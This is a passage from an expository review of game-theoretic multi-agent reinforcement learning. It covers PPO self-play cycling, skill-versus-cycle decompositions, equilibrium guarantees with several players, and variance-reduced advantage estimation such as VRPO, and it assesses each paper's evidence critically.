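Most of these results match the theory. Independent PPO finds the equilibrium when one player has a deterministic choice to settle on, and it cycles in three of the four games that have only a mixed equilibrium. The surprising exception is matching pennies (last row), where it comes within 0.011 of equilibrium. One possible explanation is that the policies started there. An untrained network usually gives all actions about the same probability, which is the equilibrium in matching pennies, and a learner that starts very close to the centre of an outward spiral can take a long time to leave. An entropy bonus, if the runs used one, would also pull the policies toward uniform play, which is the equilibrium in this game but not in the others. Good results in a game whose equilibrium is uniform are therefore weak evidence that a method can find equilibria.

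NePPO, the method that Kalanther and colleagues propose, aims to restore the favourable structure of a potential game. It searches for a shared reward function such that, when all agents cooperate to maximise it, none of them could gain much in the original game by deviating. This condition only has to hold around the cooperative solution, so NePPO can work in games that have no true potential. In the small games, however, each candidate function had a single peak, which could be at any pair of mixed strategies. Choosing the best function there amounts to searching a square of strategy pairs for the one with the least incentive to deviate, which is much easier than finding an equilibrium in a game with many decisions. The iteration counts, 500 for NePPO and 5,000 for independent PPO, aren't comparable because each NePPO iteration contains several rounds of reinforcement learning.

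The larger test was a pursuit game with six agents, partial observation and communication. The largest gain from deviating was 11.14 for NePPO, 23.90 for independent PPO, and 51.78 for MAPPO, a version of PPO that trained the agents on their summed rewards. Kalanther and colleagues estimated these gains by training a PPO agent against the frozen policies of the others. That agent may miss the true best response, so the real gains could be larger for all three methods.

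## More actions and more players

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have only two or three actions per player, so they can't show what happens to the cycles as a game grows. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning in the Generalized Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Mali and Czibula, 2023) tests PPO on a version of rock-paper-scissors with any odd number of actions and any number of players. The actions are numbered from zero. Between two different actions, the higher number wins if both are odd or both are even, and the lower number wins otherwise, so every action beats half of the others. Each player scores a point for every opponent they beat and loses a point for every opponent who beats them. A player who chooses every action with equal probability averages zero whatever the others do, and the game is in equilibrium when everyone plays this way.

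Each player was a separate PPO agent that saw every opponent's recent actions. Mali and Czibula varied the number of players from two to six, the number of actions from three to eleven, and the number of past rounds each agent saw from one to fifteen. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds. They chose the hyperparameters that gave the best convergence with two players (a batch of 200 rounds, $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$ and a learning rate of 0.0003) and used them in nearly every experiment.

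PPO did well against opponents that didn't learn. When they drew their actions from a fixed, uneven distribution, it earned about 98% of the maximum reward with a history of up to three rounds, and 87% with fifteen. Against other learners, it reached the equilibrium only in the smallest games. Two players with three actions each and a one-round history converged. Three players with three actions each settled near even mixing once the learning rate was cut to 0.0001. Average rewards rose and fell indefinitely with more than three players, or with two players who had more than five actions each.

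Mali and Czibula explain this by the same indifference as in matching pennies. When all the other players mix evenly, the last one has no reason to do the same. If that player drifts, the others adjust to exploit it and become exploitable themselves. This describes the cycle reasonably well, but it applies equally to two players with three actions, where PPO converged, so it doesn't explain why size made a difference.

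Features of Mali and Czibula's experimental design could also explain the failure. With two players, three actions and a one-round history, an agent can see only three observations. With six players and eleven actions, it can see $11^5=161{,}051$, which leaves hardly more than one round of training for each. The best policy ignores the history, but every extra observation gives the agent another chance to learn a pattern that isn't there. The tuning was also limited. Mali and Czibula report that other hyperparameters made little difference beyond two players, yet their one success with three players needed a lower learning rate. The settings they list don't include an entropy bonus, which in this game would pull the policies directly toward the equilibrium.

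Average reward can be misleading here too. Garrido-Merchán points out that it can stay flat while learners cycle. It can also fluctuate by chance when they aren't cycling. If every player chooses each action with equal probability, a player's total reward over 200 rounds has a standard deviation of about 12 with two players and three actions, and about 30 with six players and eleven actions.

Later work shows that a large number of agents needn't prevent convergence. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) used a variant of multi-agent PPO in a rock-paper-scissors game between two teams, with policies trained on 1,000 agents. From a fixed starting position, the value of the game is $-1/3$, and the variant came closer to this value than the other methods tested. But teammates share a goal, so strategically the game has two players rather than 1,000.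 A payoff close to the game's value is also weaker evidence of convergence than low exploitability.

Learning algorithms in general can be expected to have more trouble converging in larger games. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) looked across all two-player games for loops in which players who keep switching to their best responses return to where they started. These loops come to dominate as players get more actions and their interests become more opposed, and the presence of loops predicted that six learning algorithms would fail to converge. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that adding players also widens the range of settings in which one family of learning rules never settles.

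For zero-sum games, a short calculation shows the effect of adding actions. Fill an $n\times n$ payoff table with independent random numbers. A cell is a deterministic equilibrium if it is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, and the probability that the table has such a cell is

$$\frac{(n!)^2}{(2n-1)!}.$$

The chance that a random zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium is 67% when each player has two actions, 30% with three, 4% with five and 0.01% with ten. Large random games therefore almost always require mixing, and plain policy gradients circle mixed equilibria instead of reaching them, but the games people play don't have random payoffs.

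### Skill and cycles

In chess, a grandmaster beats a club player, who beats a beginner, and the grandmaster beats the beginner too. A learner that keeps beating its previous self in a game like this gets better against everyone. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every strategy has a rating and the payoff between two strategies is the difference in their ratings. They call a game cyclic if every strategy's average payoff against all strategies is zero, so that wins against some are balanced by losses to others. They proved that every symmetric zero-sum game, one in which both players have the same options, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

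The split is easy to do by hand. Suppose a game has three styles of play. Aggressive beats balanced by 4 points, balanced beats defensive by 4, and defensive beats aggressive by 1. Each style's rating is the average of its row in the payoff table, which gives 1, 0 and $-1$. The differences between the ratings form the transitive part, and the cyclic part is what remains:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-1\\-4&0&4\\1&-4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3&-3\\-3&0&3\\3&-3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

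The last matrix is rock-paper-scissors played for 3 points. Whether self-play settles depends on how large this cyclic part is compared with the ratings. If the cycle were worth 1 point, the aggressive style would beat both of the others, and learners would converge on it. Above 2 points, the defensive style beats the aggressive one and the equilibrium becomes mixed. At 3 points, a player at equilibrium is aggressive 4/9 of the time, balanced 1/9 and defensive 4/9. The defensive style has the lowest rating but is used as often as the aggressive style, which has the highest, so average results against a pool of opponents can be a poor guide to which styles a player needs.

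The split also depends on which strategies are in the table. If rock-paper-scissors lists scissors twice, rock's average rises to $+1/4$ and paper's falls to $-1/4$. The game now appears to involve some skill, although the game itself hasn't changed. Measurements of how cyclic a game is therefore reflect the sample of strategies as well as the game.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their coins among several areas and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. With 10 coins and 3 areas, a player has only 66 ways to divide the coins, yet the final agent from self-play did worse than the output of three methods that train against a pool of earlier agents. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, the full set slightly outperformed the output of two of those methods. Self-play had found useful strategies but hadn't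 combined them into a single good policy.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the cycles in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles are about equally good and counter one another. The shape narrows again toward the upper end, where skill matters more than style.

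They prove that longer games contain enormous cycles. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number, and both players then steer the game to the result prearranged for that pair of strategies. If each player can send $n$ bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible, any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies can occur. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move decides the result. But these strategies deliberately lose some games, so a learner rewarded for winning is unlikely to learn them.

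To look at more sensible play, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of a range of games. Most were search programs that looked ahead to different depths, and some of the agents tried to lose. The researchers found an equilibrium of the game in which players choose only among these agents, set aside the agents it used as the first group, and repeated the process with the rest. In the real games, the groups of middling strength were the largest. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

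This shape suggests how many opponents a learner needs. If every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, a learner that must beat its whole pool keeps rising as long as the pool is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass. In simulations with the sampled agents, learners with small pools cycled, while those with pools above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every real game. Some artificial games behaved differently. Blotto gets wider toward the top because better play means mixing over more allocations, and no pool was large enough in the disc game, which is purely cyclic.

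On this account, a bigger game can have many more cycles without being harder for a learner that starts at a skill level above most of them, for example because it uses search or has imitated human play. The evidence is incomplete, though, because results between search programs may not reflect the strategies that a neural network passes through in training, and the critical pool size can't be calculated in advance without exploring the whole game.

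### Is it size or cycling that does the harm?

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared plain PPO self-play with regularised versions in several games. The GARIP method pulls the policy toward a running average of its own past. A second method pulls it toward a periodic snapshot of itself, and a third toward a reference that never changes. To measure robustness, Savcı froze each trained policy and trained a new PPO agent to beat it. The table gives the new agent's win rate in four board games, where a lower rate means the frozen policy was more robust. Training lasted 1,000 updates, except in Hex, where it lasted 10,000.

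| Game | Board | Plain self-play | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 3×4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Connect Four | 6×7 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Othello | 8×8 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Hex | 11×11 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In Animal Shogi, a miniature relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. The exploiter's win rate against it fell steadily from 0.52 after 250 updates to 0.28 after 1,000. The plain policy also won 59% of its games against the running-average policy and 67% against the snapshot policy. In Connect Four and Othello, the exploiter's win rate against plain self-play hardly fell during training. Savcı concludes that moving references help only where plain self-play cycles and are a handicap elsewhere. In Hex, every method remained easy to beat, which Savcı attributes to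 a learner too weak for the game.

Board size predicts the results for plain self-play almost as well. Plain self-play did best on the smallest board, worse on the next, and badly on the two largest. A win rate that stays high doesn't prove cycling either, since a policy that is learning slowly or is stuck would produce the same curve. Direct evidence would be a loop among saved policies, in which a later policy beats an earlier one but loses to an even earlier one.

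Two other results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. In Connect Four and Othello, adding a running-average reference cut the exploiter's win rate by more than 40% without changing the game or the number of updates. Plain self-play also failed in much smaller games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting coins, the exploiter's return was $-1.7$ against plain self-play and about $-11$ against either moving reference. Cycling can therefore prevent learning even in a tiny game, and Hex suggests that learning can fail in a large game with or without cycling.

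Size has a clearer effect on the remedy. In a separate test on matrix games with mixed equilibria, Savcı varied the strength of the pull, which is the fraction of the way the policy moves toward its running average at each step. With up to four actions, strengths up to 0.4 caused no problems. The highest safe strength was about 0.2 with six actions, 0.1 with eight, 0.05 with ten and 0.02 with twelve. Above these limits, the policy and its average came together too early and stuck at an exploitability of around 0.1. Without the pull, the same algorithm relied on optimistic steps and came within about $10^{-7}$ of equilibrium in these games.

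### What an equilibrium strategy is worth against several opponents

With three or more players, even a learner that finds an equilibrium may not have a safe strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, if your opponent changes strategy in a way that lowers your payoff, theirs rises by the same amount. At equilibrium, your opponent can't raise their payoff by changing strategy, so they can't lower yours either. With two opponents, one can lower your payoff without raising their own, because the gain goes to the other.

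MacQueen and Wright, in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate this with a three-player game. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes $\beta$ points if player 0 is relaxing and nothing if player 0 is defending. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 1 loses $\beta$ points to player 2, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If both attack player 0 or both attack each other, no points pass between them.

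In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone scores zero. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 wins $\beta$ from player 0 and loses $\beta$ to player 2, so player 1 still scores zero. But player 0 loses $\beta$, or $2\beta$ if player 2 switches as well. Player 0 could have guaranteed zero by defending, but the definition of equilibrium also allows relaxing, which has no such guarantee.

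Part of the guarantee still holds in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games against the others. Opponents can't do more damage together than the sum of what each could do alone. MacQueen and Wright prove a bound for polymatrix games in which all players' payoffs add up to a constant. If every equilibrium of the full game is also within $\gamma$ of an equilibrium in each two-player game, a strategy learned by regret-minimising self-play can fall short of its expected payoff by at most $\gamma$ times the number of opponents. In the attack game, $\gamma$ is at least $\beta$, and player 0's loss of $2\beta$ shows why the condition on equilibria is needed.

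Mali and Czibula's generalised rock-paper-scissors is also a polymatrix game, since a player's score is the sum of its scores against each opponent. Playing every action with equal probability earns an expected score of zero against each opponent, so it guarantees an expected total of zero with any number of players. PPO failed to find a strategy that would have kept this guarantee as players were added.

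Most games with several players don't split up this neatly. In those games, regret-minimising learners can settle into strategies that depend on their shared history, and one of these strategies may do badly against new opponents. MacQueen and Wright give the example of DORA, a program that learned a version of Diplomacy without negotiation through self-play. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans. In multiplayer poker, by contrast, programs based on self-play have beaten professionals. From experiments on a multiplayer version of Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play there ends up in a part of the game that is close to polymatrix, even if the whole game isn't. However, their theorem assumes that the learner's regret per round goes to zero, which softmax policy gradient doesn't guarantee.

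### Continuous actions

In some games, players choose from infinitely many actions, such as where to post a guard or how much to bid. PPO usually handles these with a Gaussian policy, whose mean and standard deviation the network outputs. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, point out that no single Gaussian can approximate an equilibrium that plays $-1$ half the time and $1$ half the time. A Gaussian centred between the two makes 0 its most likely action, which the equilibrium never plays. Better optimisation can't fix this, because the policy can't represent the equilibrium. In their tests on sequential games, single-Gaussian PPO fell short of equilibrium in every game except Leduc poker, while a regularised mixture of several Gaussians came close.

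*DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each player's strategy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model turns random noise into an action step by step and can produce several separate clusters of actions. The paper compares this method with three others, none of them PPO. DeepFP and DiffFP are both forms of fictitious play, but DeepFP uses an ordinary neural network and DiffFP uses a diffusion model. Neural OMD combines a Gaussian policy with mirror descent, which extends multiplicative weights to continuous actions. One of the two test games is the forest game, in which guards try to intercept attackers who steal trees, and each guard or attacker adds two dimensions to a player's action. The other is a continuous version of Colonel Blotto. The table shows how the Nash gap, which is twice the exploitability, changed as the games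 grew.

| Game | Growth | DeepFP | Neural OMD | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 1 to 3 per side | 246 → 373 | 217 → 315 | 493 → 741 | 80 → 122 |
| Forest 2 | 1 to 3 per side | 330 → 687 | 314 → 500 | 358 → 822 | 264 → 301 |
| Blotto, symmetric | 6 to 10 battlefields | 6.9 → 9.5 | 6.8 → 7.2 | 0.92 → 1.51 | 0.94 → 1.72 |
| Blotto, radial | 6 to 10 battlefields | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 1.04 → 1.45 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

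Gaps rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but the rise is hard to interpret. In the forest game, three attackers can steal up to three times as much as one, and no gap tripled, so the larger payoffs alone could explain the increase there. The results also varied widely between runs, and the 95% intervals for DeepFP and Neural OMD in the first forest are wider than the gaps. However, Wang and colleagues estimated the forest gaps with a search of fixed size, which is more likely to miss the best response when there are more dimensions, so the gaps may have grown more than the estimates show.

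The choice of policy often mattered more than the number of dimensions. In symmetric Blotto with six battlefields, the two diffusion methods had gaps about one-seventh as large as those of the other two methods, whereas no method's gap doubled when the number of battlefields rose from six to ten. In the forest game, the Gaussian policy sometimes put all its guards around a single patch of trees.

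Adding action dimensions can also slow learning when the equilibrium requires no mixing. Wang and colleagues tested two diffusion methods, one using fictitious play and the other mirror descent, on a game in which two firms choose how much to produce in each of several markets. In the only equilibrium, both firms produce 3 units in every market. With 30 markets, 600 iterations of fictitious play barely reduced the distance to equilibrium. Mirror descent converged much faster, both with 30 markets and with one.

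## Noise in the gradient estimate

The spirals in matching pennies appear even when both players know their gradients exactly. PPO learners must estimate their gradients from sampled play, and in a game with a mixed equilibrium the estimates stay noisy throughout training. A robot learning to walk loses most of its randomness as it settles on movements that work, but players at a mixed equilibrium have to keep randomising. They are also indifferent among the actions they mix, so the payoff differences that determine the gradient shrink to zero as the players approach the equilibrium, while the noise stays about the same size.

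### A sampled advantage in matching pennies

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the weighted sum of surprises given earlier. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows a failure of GAE in a sequential version of matching pennies. The matcher chooses heads or tails first, and the opponent then chooses without seeing that choice. Both players choose each side with probability 1/2. The value function is exact and takes the hidden coin as an input, which is allowed during training because the players never use the value function to choose their moves. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 1.

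Suppose the matcher chooses heads. The game is worth 0 to the matcher both before and after this choice, so the first surprise is 0. Then the opponent shows a coin, the matcher wins or loses a unit, and the second surprise is $+1$ or $-1$. The advantage estimate for heads is therefore $+1$ or $-1$ every time, although the true advantage is 0. A better value function can't help, since this one has no error. If the opponent could see the matcher's coin, they would always show the other face, the value would be $-1$ from the start, and the estimate would be 0 in every round. Hidden information makes the opponent randomise, which adds noise to the matcher's estimate.

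Averaging removes the noise slowly. If the opponent shows heads 50.5% of the time, heads earns the matcher 0.01 a round on average. Each sample has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of $n$ samples has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and two standard errors shrink to 0.01 only after about 40,000 samples. An advantage of 0.001 takes about 4 million. These counts assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed during sampling, but in self-play it changes.

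A smaller $\lambda$ gives later surprises less weight. At the common setting of 0.95, the estimate in this example is $\pm0.95$. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the first surprise. It is 0 here only because the value function is exact, and any error in the next forecast would carry over in full to the estimate.

### Longer games and thinner data

With an exact value function, the error in GAE is the weighted sum of the surprises at all later moves. Fan and Farina treat dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player, Nature, so these count too. Each later surprise averages zero whatever came before it, which makes the surprises uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

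$$\text{error variance}=\sum_{k\ge1}(\gamma\lambda)^{2k}\;\mathbb E\big[A(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})^2\big].$$

Here $A$ is the true advantage to the learner of the action taken by the player to move. If every later move contributes equally and $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the variance is proportional to the number of moves remaining. With $\lambda=0.95$, the variance never exceeds about nine times what one move contributes, but the estimate depends more on forecasts.

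The noise added by a longer game depends on its payoffs. If the only payoff is $+1$ or $-1$ at the end, the variance of the result is at most 1, however long the game is. Extra moves then mostly reduce each decision's effect on the result, but the estimate of that effect remains as noisy as the result itself. In no-limit hold'em, the noise itself can grow, because a hand that begins with a bet of one or two big blinds can end with a player winning or losing 200.

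Large games also leave little data for each information state. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, Rudolph and colleagues' runs of ten million steps average only 0.43 steps per information state. The steps are very unevenly distributed because every game starts from the same empty board and few reach any particular late position. Ten million steps could provide 40,000 visits each to at most 250 information states. Fan and Farina trained for longer on the same game, but their roughly 4.1 million games of at most 18 moves could provide that many visits each to at most about 1,800 states.

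In nearly all information states, the learner can't measure small payoff differences directly. The network has to generalise, so experience in one state also changes the policy in similar states. Pooling samples this way averages out some of the noise, but it introduces errors when similar states need different mixes of actions. It also gives little help with actions that the policy never tries in any state.

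### Dividing by small probabilities

Methods based on counterfactual regret minimization need the counterfactual value of an action, which is its expected payoff multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to the information state. This value excludes the player's own probability of reaching that state. Sampled games reflect that probability, so the learner has to divide by it. This correction, known as importance sampling, is a further source of noise.

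Suppose a player reaches an information state only after ten particular choices, each with probability one half. Even if chance and the opponent always make the moves that lead there, this happens in one game out of 1,024. Dividing a payoff of 1 by this probability gives an estimate of 1,024 in that one game and 0 in the others. The average is correct, but the standard deviation is about 32. A neural network then has to learn from rare targets a thousand times larger than any real payoff, although the division doesn't waste information, because the state still gets the same number of visits. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) note in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that such estimates can be as large as the size of the game. Exploring many branches of the game in every iteration would avoid the division, but in the board game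 Stratego this would mean visiting more than $10^{200}$ information states each time, while a single sampled game visits at most 4,000.

Policy gradients can be estimated from sampled games without dividing by the player's own probability of reaching a state. Liu and colleagues base their algorithm, QFR, on a quantity that includes this probability, so it needs no such correction. They prove that at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the equilibrium of a regularised version of the game. In 100 runs on each of four small games, QFR reached lower exploitability than two sampled versions of counterfactual regret minimization. QFR also uses regularisation and optimistic steps, so the lower noise may explain only part of its lead.

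The drawback is slow learning in states that the player rarely reaches. The player's own probability of reaching a state scales down the updates there, much as the factor $\pi(a)$ does for rare actions in softmax policy gradient. To limit the problem, the proof requires the players to explore every action with some minimum probability and to learn faster at later decisions than at earlier ones. The method still worked in the experiments, which used a single learning rate.

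### Averaging over actions that could have been taken

In self-play, the training program has both players' policies and can look up the exact probability of every action. It therefore has no need to estimate the effect of the opponent's randomness from samples. Fan and Farina use this in an estimator called Q-boosting. It replaces the value function with a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. Like the value function in the example above, $Q$ takes all the hidden information as input during training and plays no part afterwards. The value of a state is then an average over the policy's actions, and each surprise compares the outcome with the forecast for the action actually taken:

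$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),\qquad \delta^+_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t),$$

$$\hat A^{\text{boost}}_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta^+_{t+k}.$$

In sequential matching pennies, an exact $Q$ gives $+1$ when the opponent's coin matches and $-1$ when it doesn't. These values equal the final payoff, so the advantage estimate is 0 in every round. An imperfect $Q$ still reduces the noise. If it predicted $+0.8$ and $-0.8$ for the opponent's two choices, the estimates would be $\pm0.2$, and the number of visits needed to detect an advantage of 0.01 would fall from 40,000 to 1,600.

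Fan and Farina prove that with $\lambda=1$ and games sampled from the current policy, Q-boosting gives an unbiased policy gradient for any fixed $Q$, however inaccurate. At each later move, the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions equals $V$, so the errors cancel on average. The remaining error is in $V(s_t)$, which is the same for every action at that decision and so doesn't affect the expected gradient.

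The second result concerns the size of the error. Suppose play can reach a later state in which the player to move mixes actions with different values. Then for any $\lambda$ above 0 there is a threshold such that, if the largest error in $Q$ is below it, Q-boosting has a smaller mean squared error than GAE with a perfect value function. With $L$ moves left, including the current one, the threshold is

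$$\xi=\frac{\sqrt{\text{error variance of GAE}}}{(1+\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k}.$$

The allowed error in $Q$ is $1/4$ in sequential matching pennies and shrinks as games get longer. At the start of an 18-move game with payoffs of $\pm1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the error can't exceed about 0.04. The condition applies to every state and action, including those the learner never samples, and nobody can verify it for a neural network in a large game. It is sufficient but not necessary, so Q-boosting may still help when $Q$ is less accurate, but only experiments can show whether it does. Fan and Farina use $\lambda=0.95$ in practice, and for that setting they prove that the gradient is unbiased only when $Q$ is exact.

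The estimator sums over all available actions, so it works best when there are few. Fan and Farina therefore split complicated decisions into several steps. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game, this cuts the largest number of options a player faces at once from 27,472 to 35. In no-limit hold'em, a player chooses the size of a raise one digit at a time, with at most 16 options per step.

### How well VRPO plays

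Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) is PPO with Q-boosting and a penalty that pulls the policy toward uniform play. Fan and Farina compared it with four other policy-gradient methods on abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt dark hex and a two-player version of liar's dice. The four were independent PPO; MAPPO, here a PPO variant whose value function takes hidden information as input; magnetic mirror descent, a regularised method; and phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO. With shared settings and five runs per method, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every other method's in all three games. It took 4% to 9% more computing time than MAPPO.

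The size of this lead depends on the strength of the regularisation. The table compares VRPO with the best of the other four methods, first at the shared strength of 0.1 and then with each method at its own best strength. The last two columns compare VRPO with the worst of the others at 0.02, the weakest setting tested.

| Game | VRPO, shared | Best other, shared | VRPO, own best | Best other, own best | VRPO, weak | Worst other, weak |
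|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.325 | 0.173 |
| Liar's dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.330 | 0.211 |

VRPO's figures in the second and fourth columns differ slightly because they come from separate sets of runs. VRPO did best at the shared strength in all three games, whereas the other methods nearly always did better at 0.05. With each method at its own best strength, VRPO's lead shrinks to between 3% and 14%, which is less than two standard errors in each game. This second comparison is slightly unfair to VRPO because it takes the lowest of sixteen results for the other methods but the lowest of four for VRPO. Even so, the evidence that VRPO outperforms other well-tuned methods is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

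VRPO also beat MAPPO in runs at $\lambda=0$, by 12% to 25%, compared with 21% to 37% at $\lambda=0.95$. At $\lambda=0$, the terms in $Q(s_t,a_t)$ cancel and Q-boosting has the same form as GAE, so it has no sampled later actions to average out. A good part of the improvement must therefore come from other differences, such as more accurate forecasts. VRPO trains $Q$ on games from the last 64 iterations as well as the current one, and its training targets average over the next action.

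At the weakest regularisation, VRPO was the worst of the five methods in every game. It was also the worst with a clipping range of 0.2, the value in PPO's original tests, instead of 0.02. Fan and Farina don't explain this. It may be because a less noisy gradient follows the game's own dynamics more closely, and without enough regularisation those dynamics circle a mixed equilibrium or move away from it.

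In Dou Dizhu, which has at least $10^{53}$ information states, Fan and Farina could measure only VRPO's results against other programs. They trained it for 55 hours on four GPUs, for about as many steps as PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program in their comparison. Over 100,000 deals, each played with the roles swapped, VRPO won an average of $0.152\pm0.004$ points a game against PerfectDou and $0.286\pm0.004$ against the older DouZero (± one standard error). VRPO was better in both roles. Against PerfectDou's landlord, VRPO's peasants earned 0.81 points, while PerfectDou's peasants earned 0.60. PerfectDou's peasants earned only 0.51 against VRPO's landlord.

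Fan and Farina call this a new state of the art. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, make the same claim for their program Ataraxos, which also beat PerfectDou and DouZero. These matches don't show which of the two new programs is stronger.

The poker result is less certain. VRPO trained on about 330 million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, then played a million against Slumbot, a strong program based on counterfactual regret minimization. It won $33\pm19$ thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the 19 is again one standard error, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors above zero, and Fan and Farina don't consider it a decisive win. A standard error of that size would also imply a standard deviation of about 19 big blinds per hand, so even a million hands would be too few to reliably detect such a small edge. During training,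 the advantage estimates varied much less under VRPO than under independent PPO or MAPPO, which is direct evidence that VRPO reduces noise in this game.

For the matches in both large games, Fan and Farina averaged the network's weights over the last several thousand training iterations to remove noise from individual updates. Averaging can work here because the networks come from a single run and differ only slightly, unlike two networks trained separately. They also sharpened the policy, so that in Dou Dizhu it always played its most probable action. The match results are therefore weak evidence of how close the trained mixed strategy was to equilibrium.

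### How noise can stall learning

Noise can also stop progress. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) explains some of PPO's plateaus by treating each round of data collection and training as one large, noisy optimisation step. The step's size is how far the policy moves before PPO collects new data. The noise is the difference between the change estimated from the batch and the change that would actually improve the policy.

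They illustrate the idea by minimising $|x|^2$ in 50 dimensions with noise of total size about 3 added to each gradient. A step of size $\eta$ shrinks the distance to the minimum but also adds noise, and the two effects balance at a typical distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\,\eta}{4(1-\eta)}}.$$

With larger steps, the process stalls farther from the minimum, but with smaller steps it takes longer to get close. With $\eta=0.9$, it stalls about 4.5 units from the minimum, and with $\eta=0.1$, about 0.5 units. With $\eta=0.003$, it would eventually get within 0.08 units, but after 300 steps it has covered only about 84% of the distance.

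Beukman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained PPO to move 512 different simulated robots to a goal. They controlled the outer step with a variant of PPO that clips changes relative to a moving average of past policies, where an older average restricts changes more. When the average was too recent, performance levelled off early, but the gradients and policy changes stayed large because the policy was bouncing around a good solution rather than settling at a bad one.

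In their most convincing test, the researchers changed the size of the outer step partway through training. Stalled runs began improving as soon as they reduced the step, and reached the level of runs that had used the small step throughout. When they increased the step in a successful run, performance fell to the lower plateau. This rules out a damaged network or uninformative data as the cause of the stalling. Tuning the learning rate within each round couldn't make up for an outer step that was too large, but larger batches made large steps less harmful.

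Beukman and colleagues then applied the idea to Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the standard 2,048 copies of the environment running in parallel, PPO stopped improving before ten billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million copies, which provide more data per update and make the outer step smaller, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. They found that a learning rate five times lower also avoided the early plateau, but training then took too long to be practical.

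All of these were single-agent tasks with frequent rewards, so applying the results to games is an inference. It is plausible in one respect, because PPO uses the same outer loop in self-play, and the useful signal fades near a mixed equilibrium while the noise remains. But in Beukman and colleagues' account, smaller steps or larger batches bring the policy closer to a solution because the average update points toward it, whereas in matching pennies the average update never points toward the equilibrium.

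The earlier calculation for matching pennies can include this noise. Suppose both players start exactly at the equilibrium and estimate their gradients from batches of $B$ rounds. Near the equilibrium, one round gives a gradient estimate of about $+2$ or $-2$, so a batch average has a variance of about $4/B$. Combined with the outward drift, this gives an expected squared distance after $n$ simultaneous steps of size $h$ of roughly

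$$\frac{(1+16h^2)^n-1}{2B}.$$

With exact gradients, players who start at the equilibrium would never leave it. With $h=0.05$ and batches of 100 rounds, they are typically 0.1 away after 28 steps, the distance at which the lap in the earlier table began. Increasing the batch size to 10,000 rounds delays this by only about 107 steps, to about step 135, because nothing pulls the players back once the noise has moved them. Smaller steps and larger batches can bring learners closer to a mixed equilibrium only if something else, such as regularisation, makes the average update move them toward it.

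## Finding the strategies worth playing

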